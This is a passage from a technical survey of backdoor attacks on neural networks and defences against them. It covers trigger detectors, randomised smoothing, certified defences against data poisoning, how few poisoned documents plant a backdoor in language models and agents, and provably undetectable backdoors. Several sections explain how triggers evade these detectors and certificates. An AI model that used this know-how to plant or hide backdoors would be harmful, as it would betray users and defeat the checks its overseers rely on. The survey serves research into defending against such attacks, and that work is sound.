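where yₙᵢ is the probability the network gives class i for the nth blend. A low H means that the network is confident about nearly every blend. The defender measures H on clean images and sets the alarm at a low percentile, so no triggered examples are necessary. Unlike Grosse's W, H doesn't measure whether the blends get the same class. A network that confidently gave each blend a different class would also have a low H.

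When set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of the main tests on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. With a shallower CIFAR-10 network, it missed 0.6%. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% with a square trigger and none with a heart-shaped one. In most of the CIFAR-10 images it missed, the trigger no longer worked. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs, and checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. STRIP also detected a faint cartoon trigger covering the whole image, although the gap between clean and triggered images was small.

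STRIP depends on the trigger working regardless of the rest of the picture. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in which the trigger worked on seven of the ten classes, with an attack success rate of 98.2%. It succeeded only 19.7% of the time on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropy values (H) for clean and triggered images overlapped, and the team concluded that STRIP was ineffective without known triggered examples.

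They also tested an attack that trains the network to give random labels to blended images that contain the trigger. This made H similar for clean and triggered inputs and left the ASR at 99.95%. However, H for clean images was then always above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender could tell that something was wrong with the model.

A trigger that is one complete image escapes STRIP without extra effort from the attacker. Suppose the trigger works within a distance of 1 and the photographs STRIP blends with it are about 16 away. An equal blend moves the image by about 8, far outside the trigger region, and the network treats the result like any other blend. Gao and colleagues leave out attacks on single inputs because, they argue, an attacker could use an adversarial example instead. But an adversarial example requires altering the input, and an attacker may want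 the wrong answer for an unaltered one.

Other detectors test for the same kind of stability. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all the pixel values by increasing amounts and flags images whose label stays the same. Scaling also moves the image in input space, so a backdoor with a narrow trigger region should escape this detector too. *IBD-PSC* (2024) leaves the image unchanged, amplifies some of the model's parameters and checks whether the network stays confident. An exact trigger therefore reaches the network intact, but whether it still works depends on how the amplification shifts its latent vector. The detector's reported tests on CIFAR-10 used triggers that work on many images.

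To catch a narrow trigger, the defender has to flag inputs whose answers change under a slight disturbance. *Probe before You Talk* describes doing this by paraphrasing the input and comparing the answers before and after. This can cause false alarms, because the answer for an ordinary input near the boundary between two classes can also change. The same paper notes a similar problem with deleting words, since removing the sensitive word from a harmful prompt can change the model's response even when the prompt contains no trigger.

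### A vote over Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote. For a classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every value in the input. Unlike the defences above, this one comes with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, consider an input x for which f gives the leading class to a share of at least p_A of noisy copies, and any other class to at most p_B. They prove that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

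R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Many different classifiers could have produced the original vote, and the proof identifies the one that loses the most support when the cloud moves. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. After the move, the leading class still has a share of

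Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius can follow from the vote shares alone, because f might really be this worst case.

The theorem holds for any f, even one whose weights an attacker wrote. The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same class, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius grows only to 0.95.

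More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy | σ |
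|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

If a clean image has a certificate of radius 0.5, no trigger that moves it by less than 0.5 can change the prediction. Many triggers move an image much further. For example, a 3×3 patch can move a small colour image by up to 5.2, which is larger than every radius in the table.

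A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays constant, not that it is correct. If the input already contains a trigger that survives the noise, the attacker's answer wins the vote and is certified.

Smoothing usually requires a classifier trained on noisy images, which is a problem for a defender who received a finished model. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a solution called denoised smoothing, in which the defender puts a separately trained denoiser in front of the model and smooths the combination. The theorem still applies because the combination is itself a classifier.

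### Same radius, different shape

Whether a trigger survives the vote depends on both the shape and the radius of its region. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 0.25·√3,072, or about 13.9.

Suppose first that the trigger region is a ball of radius 1 around one complete image. A noisy copy of that image stays inside the ball only if the noise vector is shorter than 1, which has a probability below 1 in 10²⁸⁰⁰. The network therefore classifies the copies as ordinary noisy pictures, and the backdoor gets no votes.

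If the region is instead a half-space and the image lies 1 inside its boundary, the shortest way out is again 1. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has a standard deviation of 0.25. A noisy copy would have to move four standard deviations towards the boundary to escape, so Φ(4), or 99.997%, of the copies stay inside and nearly every vote goes to the attacker.

Patches fall between these extremes. The table is based on the assumption that the backdoor works as long as the values the trigger fixes stay within a total distance of 1 from their intended values, regardless of the rest of the image.

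| Trigger region | Typical noise that matters | Copies that still trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, entered to depth 1 | 0.25 | 99.997% |
| One pixel (3 values) | 0.43 | 99.9% |
| 3×3 patch (27 values) | 1.3 | 5% |
| Complete image (3,072 values) | 13.9 | practically none |

All four triggers have an effective radius of 1. A defender who knew only the radius could not predict whether smoothing would work.

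More noise doesn't help against a backdoor that fires on a half-space of input space, because smoothing a linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged, as Cohen and colleagues prove. For an input 0.01 inside the half-space, 51.6% of the noisy copies also lie inside it, so the attacker narrowly wins the vote.

The neurons in stealth attacks also fire in a half-space, but in latent space. Noise added to an image first passes through earlier layers, which can shift the latent vector in a consistent direction, so the calculation does not apply directly. Language models complicate it further by rescaling their latent vectors. Suppose the trigger prompt's latent vector has length 1 and the defender adds noise of length 0.2, spread over thousands of directions, before the rescaling. The noise is almost at right angles to the vector and turns it by about 11 degrees. A neuron that fires only within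 5.7 degrees of the original vector would then fire on almost none of the noisy copies. The defender would still have to check how well the model answers ordinary prompts with that much noise added.

### The immunisation theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply smoothing to backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their model h outputs a number between −1 and 1, for example a score for approving a loan. The defender replaces it with its average over Gaussian noise,

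h̃(x) = E[h(x + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The theorem makes two promises. The first limits how fast the new model can change between two inputs:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖.

This needs no assumption about h beyond its range, and none about the data. The second concerns accuracy. If f* is the true function and d the number of input values, the average error satisfies

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d.

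Here the theorem requires the true function to have Lipschitz constant L and the inputs to be spread uniformly over some region of finite volume. These assumptions are about the task rather than the model, which makes sense when an attacker may have supplied the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the protection as lasting up to a distance of about σ. The printed formula stops being informative sooner. Two outputs between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2, and the bound exceeds 2 once the inputs are more than 0.52σ apart. A direct calculation gives the stronger limit

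|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 2·(2Φ(‖x − y‖/2σ) − 1).

Changing an input by a distance of σ can change its score by at most 0.77, so a clean input with a score of 0.9 would keep a positive score. At 4σ, the limit is 1.91, which allows almost any reversal.

The accuracy guarantee is weak for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so a true function that takes both the values −1 and 1 must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least 2/√d. The added error in the bound is then at least 4σ. With σ = 0.25, this is at least 1, which is the error from always answering 0 when the right answer is −1 or 1. Real performance can be much better than the bound, as the ImageNet results suggest. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend measuring it, which is safe because the first guarantee holds whatever the accuracy.

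The theorem does not cover larger changes. An attacker who knows σ can use a trigger that moves the input much further and can design the backdoor to tolerate the noise, for instance with an error-correcting code. The defender could increase σ, but enough noise makes the model useless on clean inputs. The method therefore needs something else to limit the size of the trigger, such as a person or program that would notice a large change.

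### Corrupting the whole neighbourhood

An attacker may not need to move the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The supplier keeps a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always passes. Smoothing relies on the model being right about most points near the input x*, but the supplier chooses x* and can make the model wrong about all of them, so the vote is wrong too.

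This is consistent with the 2022 theorem. A function that is wrong throughout a neighbourhood can still change slowly, and the theorem's accuracy guarantee is for the average over all inputs, which one small region barely affects.

To corrupt a neighbourhood of x*, the attacker can use a half-space that extends only 1 beyond x*. This captures 99.997% of the votes, and a single neuron can create it. Accuracy on other inputs is unaffected if the attacker chooses a direction in which they do not extend as far as x*. A ball would have to be much larger. In the 3,072-dimensional example, it would need a radius of about 14 to contain most of the noisy copies, and it might then also contain other people's photographs.

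Experiments have tested parts of this objection. In the face-recognition attack by Chen's team, the network gave the wrong name to all 20 noisy copies of each key photograph, so a vote over those copies would have unanimously favoured the attacker. However, the noise was about 20 times weaker than σ = 0.25. Similarly, Li's attack with varied triggers trains the network to give the attacker's answer for shifted and flipped copies as well.

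*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) attacks the certificates by poisoning the training data with correctly labelled examples. This reduces the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30%, even when the defender uses training methods designed for smoothing. The poison also transferred to other training methods and architectures. Poisoned data can therefore weaken the vote across a class, but a smaller radius does not by itself make a prediction wrong, and the attack does not target a single input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite later work by Schneider and colleagues (2024) as evidence that poisoned data can defeat smoothing even when the training is honest.

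No test by Chen, Li or the certificate study ran the full Gaussian vote at a chosen input x* after the weights had been altered to give a wrong answer around it. The geometry leaves little doubt that such an attack can work on a simple classifier, but how much noise it could withstand in a large network is unknown. Possible remedies use randomness somewhere other than around x*. *RAB* (2020) adds noise to whole training sets, while the 2024 paper by Goldwasser's team queries the model at random points that the attacker has no reason to have corrupted.

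## Guarantees for training on poisoned data

A vote over noisy copies of an input can fail when the attacker supplies the weights. A defender who trains the model has an advantage because the attacker controls only some of the training examples. Several methods use that limit to prove that a small amount of poisoning can't change a given prediction.

### Which predictions a certificate equates

Let F(D, x) be the answer to input x after training on data D. Let D be the clean training set, D′ the poisoned one, x a clean input and x′ the same input with the trigger. A user would like a proof that

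F(D′, x′) = F(D, x),

so that poison and trigger together change nothing. Most certificates prove something weaker:

F(D′, x′) = F(D, x′).

The trigger is present on both sides of the second equation, so the certificate excludes any harm from the poison but not from the trigger itself. For example, if the trigger is a large picture of a cat pasted over most of a photograph of a dog, a network trained on clean data may well answer "cat", and a poisoned network that gives the same answer satisfies the equation. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered only on the assumption that the trigger fails on a model trained without poison. A small patch usually meets that condition.

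If the trigger is one complete, unaltered photograph, x and x′ are the same image and the two equations are identical, so the defender needs only the weaker certificate.

### Noise on the whole training set

The first attempt extended randomised smoothing from a single input to the entire training process. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training and prediction as one function of the training images, their labels and the test image. They randomly changed a tenth of these values, trained a network on the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. The smoothed answer is the one most of the networks give.

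Wang and colleagues' certificate is of the stronger kind, F(D′, x′) = F(D, x), because they add noise to the test image as well as the training data. It holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of pixels and labels in total. They tested it with 100 black-and-white training images of the digits 1 and 7. For 36% of test images, the smoothed classifier's answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any two changes. A one-pixel trigger planted in a single relabelled image can already take three changes: the pixel in the training image, that image's label and the same pixel in the test image. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but of limited use with existing smoothing methods.

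*RAB* develops the idea for larger networks and colour images. It works as follows:

1. The defender makes N copies of the training set and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every image. The labels stay as they are.
2. The defender trains one network on each copy.
3. Each network gets its own fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of its weights. The defender adds this pattern to every test image, since the network has only ever seen noisy ones.
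4. The networks vote, and the defender uses the vote to calculate a lower limit p_A on the leading class's share and an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's.

If the attacker has added patterns δ₁, δ₂ and so on to the training images, the answer is certified when

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the same as in the formula for smoothing a single input, but the left-hand side adds up the changes to all the training images. If r images carry the same pattern, the limit on the pattern's size is proportional to 1/√r.

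With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 networks that all agree, the limit is about 0.49. That is enough to cover 24 images with a pattern of size 0.1, but too small for even one image in which a colour pixel goes from black to white, a distance of 1.73, let alone a 3×3 patch.

RAB certifies that two models make the same prediction on a triggered input. One is trained on images containing the attacker's patterns, and the other on the same images without the patterns but still with the attacker's labels. The second model therefore isn't quite clean, since its training data includes some unmarked dogs labelled "cat". This matters little for patches, because networks mostly ignore such label noise, but it removes the protection when the trigger is one complete photograph. An attacker who relabels that photograph without changing its pixels has added no pattern, so the two training sets are identical and the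 certificate holds trivially.

The table shows results for three triggers of size 0.1: one pixel, four pixels and faint noise over the whole image. The last two columns cover only triggered images that fooled an ordinarily trained network. The certified share is the fraction of images whose answer is both guaranteed and correct.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images correct, RAB | Certified |
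|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| Imagenette | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

Accuracy on clean images barely drops, but the tests were small. They used pretrained networks fine-tuned on 60 MNIST images or 50 CIFAR-10 images, 0.1% of the usual training sets, and still required training 1,000 networks for each dataset. On MNIST, a method without any guarantee, which clusters the networks' internal activations and discards suspicious training images, classified 57% to 64% of the triggered images correctly.

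Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote of the most similar training examples, need much less computation, because the effect of the noise can be calculated exactly without training anything. This method certified 33% to 42% of the triggered cases on a table of data about spam emails, but less than 2% on images.

### A vote among models that share no data

The guarantee from partition voting assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples instead of on the size of the changes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example alone determines which part it goes into, so adding one example can't move any of the others. The models vote at inference.

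An inserted or deleted example affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 50 models vote 35 for "dog" and 10 for "cat", with the other five votes spread over other classes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "dog" to "cat". After 12 of them the vote is 23 to 22, and "dog" still wins. After 13 it is 22 to 23. In general, the answer survives

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2⌋

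insertions or deletions, or one fewer in some cases where a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the altered version may land in a different part. The answer in the example therefore survives six altered examples.

The certificate proves that F(D′, x′) = F(D, x′), meaning that training on the poisoned set D′ gives the same prediction for x′ as training on the clean set D, provided the two sets differ by at most the certified number of examples. The defender doesn't need to see the clean set. For example, if the vote on the poisoned data is 35 to 10, removing up to 12 poisoned examples can't change the prediction, so the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

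This argument doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like or how wide its region is, so partition voting covers a single-point trigger exactly as well as a patch. None of the defences based on searching, smoothing or augmentation can do this. The face-recognition attack by Chen's team succeeded with five poisoned copies of one photograph. Those copies could have changed at most five votes, so a lead of 11 votes would have guaranteed the same answer as training on clean data.

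A lead that large is hard to get, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions after which at least half of all test images are still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
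| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |

A network can learn to read digits from 50 examples, but 200 are too few for it to learn to recognise animals. On CIFAR-10, protection against nine poisoned examples lowers accuracy by more than 20 points compared with an ordinary network. The trade-off is far better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn visual features from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 89.0%, and half the images were certified against 392 changed labels. This version gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds or alters images.

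Later work improves the scheme but does not remove the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models in a planned way, which improves the certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests why large improvements may be impossible. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already optimal up to a constant factor.

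### Certificates for generated text

Earlier certificates for text covered classification. Generated text is harder to certify because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble of models vote on each token and add the winner to every model's context before the next vote. The guarantee for a passage is then limited by its least secure token.

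Defences that choose the output by vote can offer two guarantees. Stability means that the poison can't change the output at all. Validity means that the poison can't produce one particular harmful output. Validity is easier to prove because the attacker has to move enough votes to the harmful output, not just away from the winner.

In their largest test, they fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among software tools, training each copy on a separate 100 of 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the copies' vote produce a different valid tool call. The most that 500 models could guarantee is 250. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though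 running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

The guarantees were weaker for open-ended answers. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, plain voting guaranteed that an average of about six tokens would stay unchanged if one training example was poisoned, and less than one token if nine were. Voting gave much more protection in practice than it guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

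All these guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every copy, and their votes would no longer be independent in the way the proof requires.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can affect one model. It was originally designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together and then adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

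Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, give the definition. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D gives a model in S) + δ.

For backdoors, let S be the set of models that give the attacker's answer to the triggered input x′. The inequality then limits how far the probability of that answer can differ between poisoned and clean training. As in partition voting, the comparison is on the same triggered input, but this guarantee doesn't make the predictions equal.

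If the training sets differ in k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε), and the δ term grows too. Suppose that ε = 0.1, a strict setting, and that a model trained on clean data would give the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Ten poisoned examples give a factor of e, so the backdoor works at most 2.7% of the time (ignoring δ). With 250 poisoned examples, the factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion, so the bound is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound already exceeds 100% at 47 examples, or at five if ε = 1.

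Experiments often show more protection than the bound guarantees. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019), poisoning 1% of the data gave an image classifier a backdoor with an attack success rate of 97%, and private training kept the rate below 0.5% in every test. *Amulet* (2025) reports that DP-SGD with ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter language model when few records were poisoned, and lowered accuracy by less than eight points. It did not suppress a backdoor planted with 3,367 records, because so many records pushed the weights in the same direction that limiting each record's influence was no longer enough.

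Why private training works is less clear. Razmi and colleagues found that more noise lowered both accuracy and attack success rate, at a rate that depended on the optimiser. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether privacy itself causes the benefit. One analysis cited in *Amulet* attributes the benefit entirely to shortening the gradients, with settings too loose to certify anything. The RAB team also tried private networks in its own scheme and saw no significant gain in certified accuracy.

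Razmi's team had good results with PATE, a private training method. Teacher models, each trained on a separate part of the data, label public examples by a noisy vote, and a student model learns from those labels. The team attributes PATE's success against backdoors to this splitting of the data, which makes the method similar to partition voting. They also tested methods that keep only the labels private. When there was little poison, one of these, ALIBI, eliminated the backdoor with the best accuracy of all the methods.

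### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

All these certificates hold only if few training examples are poisoned. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2025 by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish.

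The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched languages.

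Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirm in *SilentCall* that the number of poisoned examples matters, but show that the number needed isn't always 250. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to make a hidden extra tool call once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, it depended largely on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data did affect how narrowly the backdoors fired. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also fired without the trigger.

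Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's command. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, roughly 500,000 documents, a rare-string trigger succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded on 1.4%, in a single run. This behaviour is evidently much harder to plant than gibberish, and it also had to survive the later training on clean data.

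A second trigger in the same study was any file path containing a certain company's name, and it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts. It worked equally well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a broad pattern rather than a list of strings.

The effect of model size is unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison that makes a model prefer one entity to another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies differ too much in the behaviours tested and the later training for a direct comparison.

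Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, partly explain why so few poisoned examples are enough. They solve a simplified model exactly, using one neuron with a squared term trained on two clusters of data. If the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, the trigger only has to be about three times as strong. Adapting features therefore makes small poisoned shares easier to exploit, but the result doesn't imply that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. With the same number of poisoned examples and 20 times as much clean data, the trigger would still have to be about twice as strong.

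### Certificates against 250 documents

None of the certificates comes close to covering 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. Differential privacy would need an ε of 0.004 to keep the factor at 2.7. RAB adds noise to pixel values, which has no direct equivalent for tokenized documents.

Partition voting would need a lead of about 500 votes and therefore at least 500 models. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Split among 500 models, that data would give each about 520 million tokens, which at the same ratio suits a model with 26 million parameters. Models that small would be far too weak to be useful, even if they all agreed.

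However, partition voting may protect against more poison than its certificate guarantees, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. Suppose that the defender trains only five models, each on 52 billion tokens, enough for 2.6 billion parameters. The certificate then covers at most two poisoned documents. But 250 documents spread evenly over five parts leave 50 in each, and 100 weren't enough at any model size that Souly's team tested, so probably none of the five would learn the backdoor. If each model needs 250 documents, an attacker who wants to backdoor three of the five needs 750 if they can predict the hash function and about 1,250 if they can't. That is three to five times as many as for a single model, but the defender has to use much smaller models and compute five times as many answers.

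## What can be proved when the attacker supplies the model

A defender who receives a finished model can't limit the number of poisoned examples, so the certificates for training on poisoned data don't apply. Inspecting the model before using it can also fail. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one.

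### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The proof has a black-box version, in which the tester can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the tester also has the weights and the training data.

The black-box result covers every kind of model. The attacker adds a component that checks part of the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A valid signature activates the backdoor. A small change can turn any input into a trigger, so the trigger region is an enormous number of scattered points. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. Trigger inversion therefore fails here, no matter how well it searches narrow regions. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute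 but hard to reverse.

The signature check itself isn't hidden, however. Someone who reads the weights may recognise it and refuse the model.

The white-box result closes this gap, but only for two simple types of network. One is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The other uses random Fourier features, in which a layer of random weights is followed by cosines and then a final layer, the only part that is trained. The attacker runs the agreed training on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding a secret vector to almost any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the network's answer.

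The tampered weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise in almost every direction. They form evenly spaced bands only along the secret direction, and detecting those bands is as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on. The proof for ReLU networks is based on a different problem, sparse PCA, which is to detect a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few coordinates.

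An audit of the training run would therefore miss the backdoor unless the client also controlled the random numbers. Fine-tuning may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero under every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, although a model that can't be fine-tuned would look suspicious. They left open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

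In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the second type of network with ordinary numerical software. On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The secret vector changed 86.9% of the answers, or 99.8% after the team tightened one setting. The team ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, and found no difference from a clean model.

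These tests are weak evidence of undetectability. None of them involved a search for the secret direction. They raised no false alarms on pairs of clean models, but that doesn't show they could detect a backdoor. The inputs had at most 128 numbers, and Collins and colleagues don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. In the smallest case, the secret involved 5 of 64 coordinates, which leaves only 7.6 million combinations to search. They did not test further training, smoothing or a detector that adapts its queries, and they did not reproduce the proof of hardness.

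A random fake key also changed 48.9% of the answers, so somebody without the real key could probably change an answer within a few tries. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a similar theoretical point in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than one who has it, so a backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage.

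### Deeper networks and poisoned labels

The 2022 white-box proofs don't apply directly to the networks people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, but a pretrained network's weights follow no known formula. That paper extends the sparse-PCA approach to pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to convolutional networks and transformers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 construction also covers language models, but it is far from practical, and even its clean models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

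Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The backdoor lets anyone who knows a secret vector add it to any input and leave the output almost unchanged. Nobody without the vector can efficiently find two different inputs with such similar outputs. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in telling the backdoored network from a clean one, ignoring logarithmic factors. When a million numbers are compressed to 100, this limit is about 1%.

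Unlimited computing power would be enough to find such a vector, but clean networks of this type also contain such vectors. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one. The second condition also requires smoothness, so smoothness offers no protection against this backdoor.

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve the same secrecy. Training can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. If training does install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

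Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender's examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor. If the trigger is a single point, the only such example is the trigger itself, so the theorem doesn't help the defender find it.

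### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game played with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from a known class F.
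2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but may differ from f on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function, can draw more inputs from D and knows ε. The attacker knows the defender's method. The game includes exact single-point triggers. For example, if inputs are equally likely 20-bit strings, a function that differs from f at one point has an ε of about one in a million.

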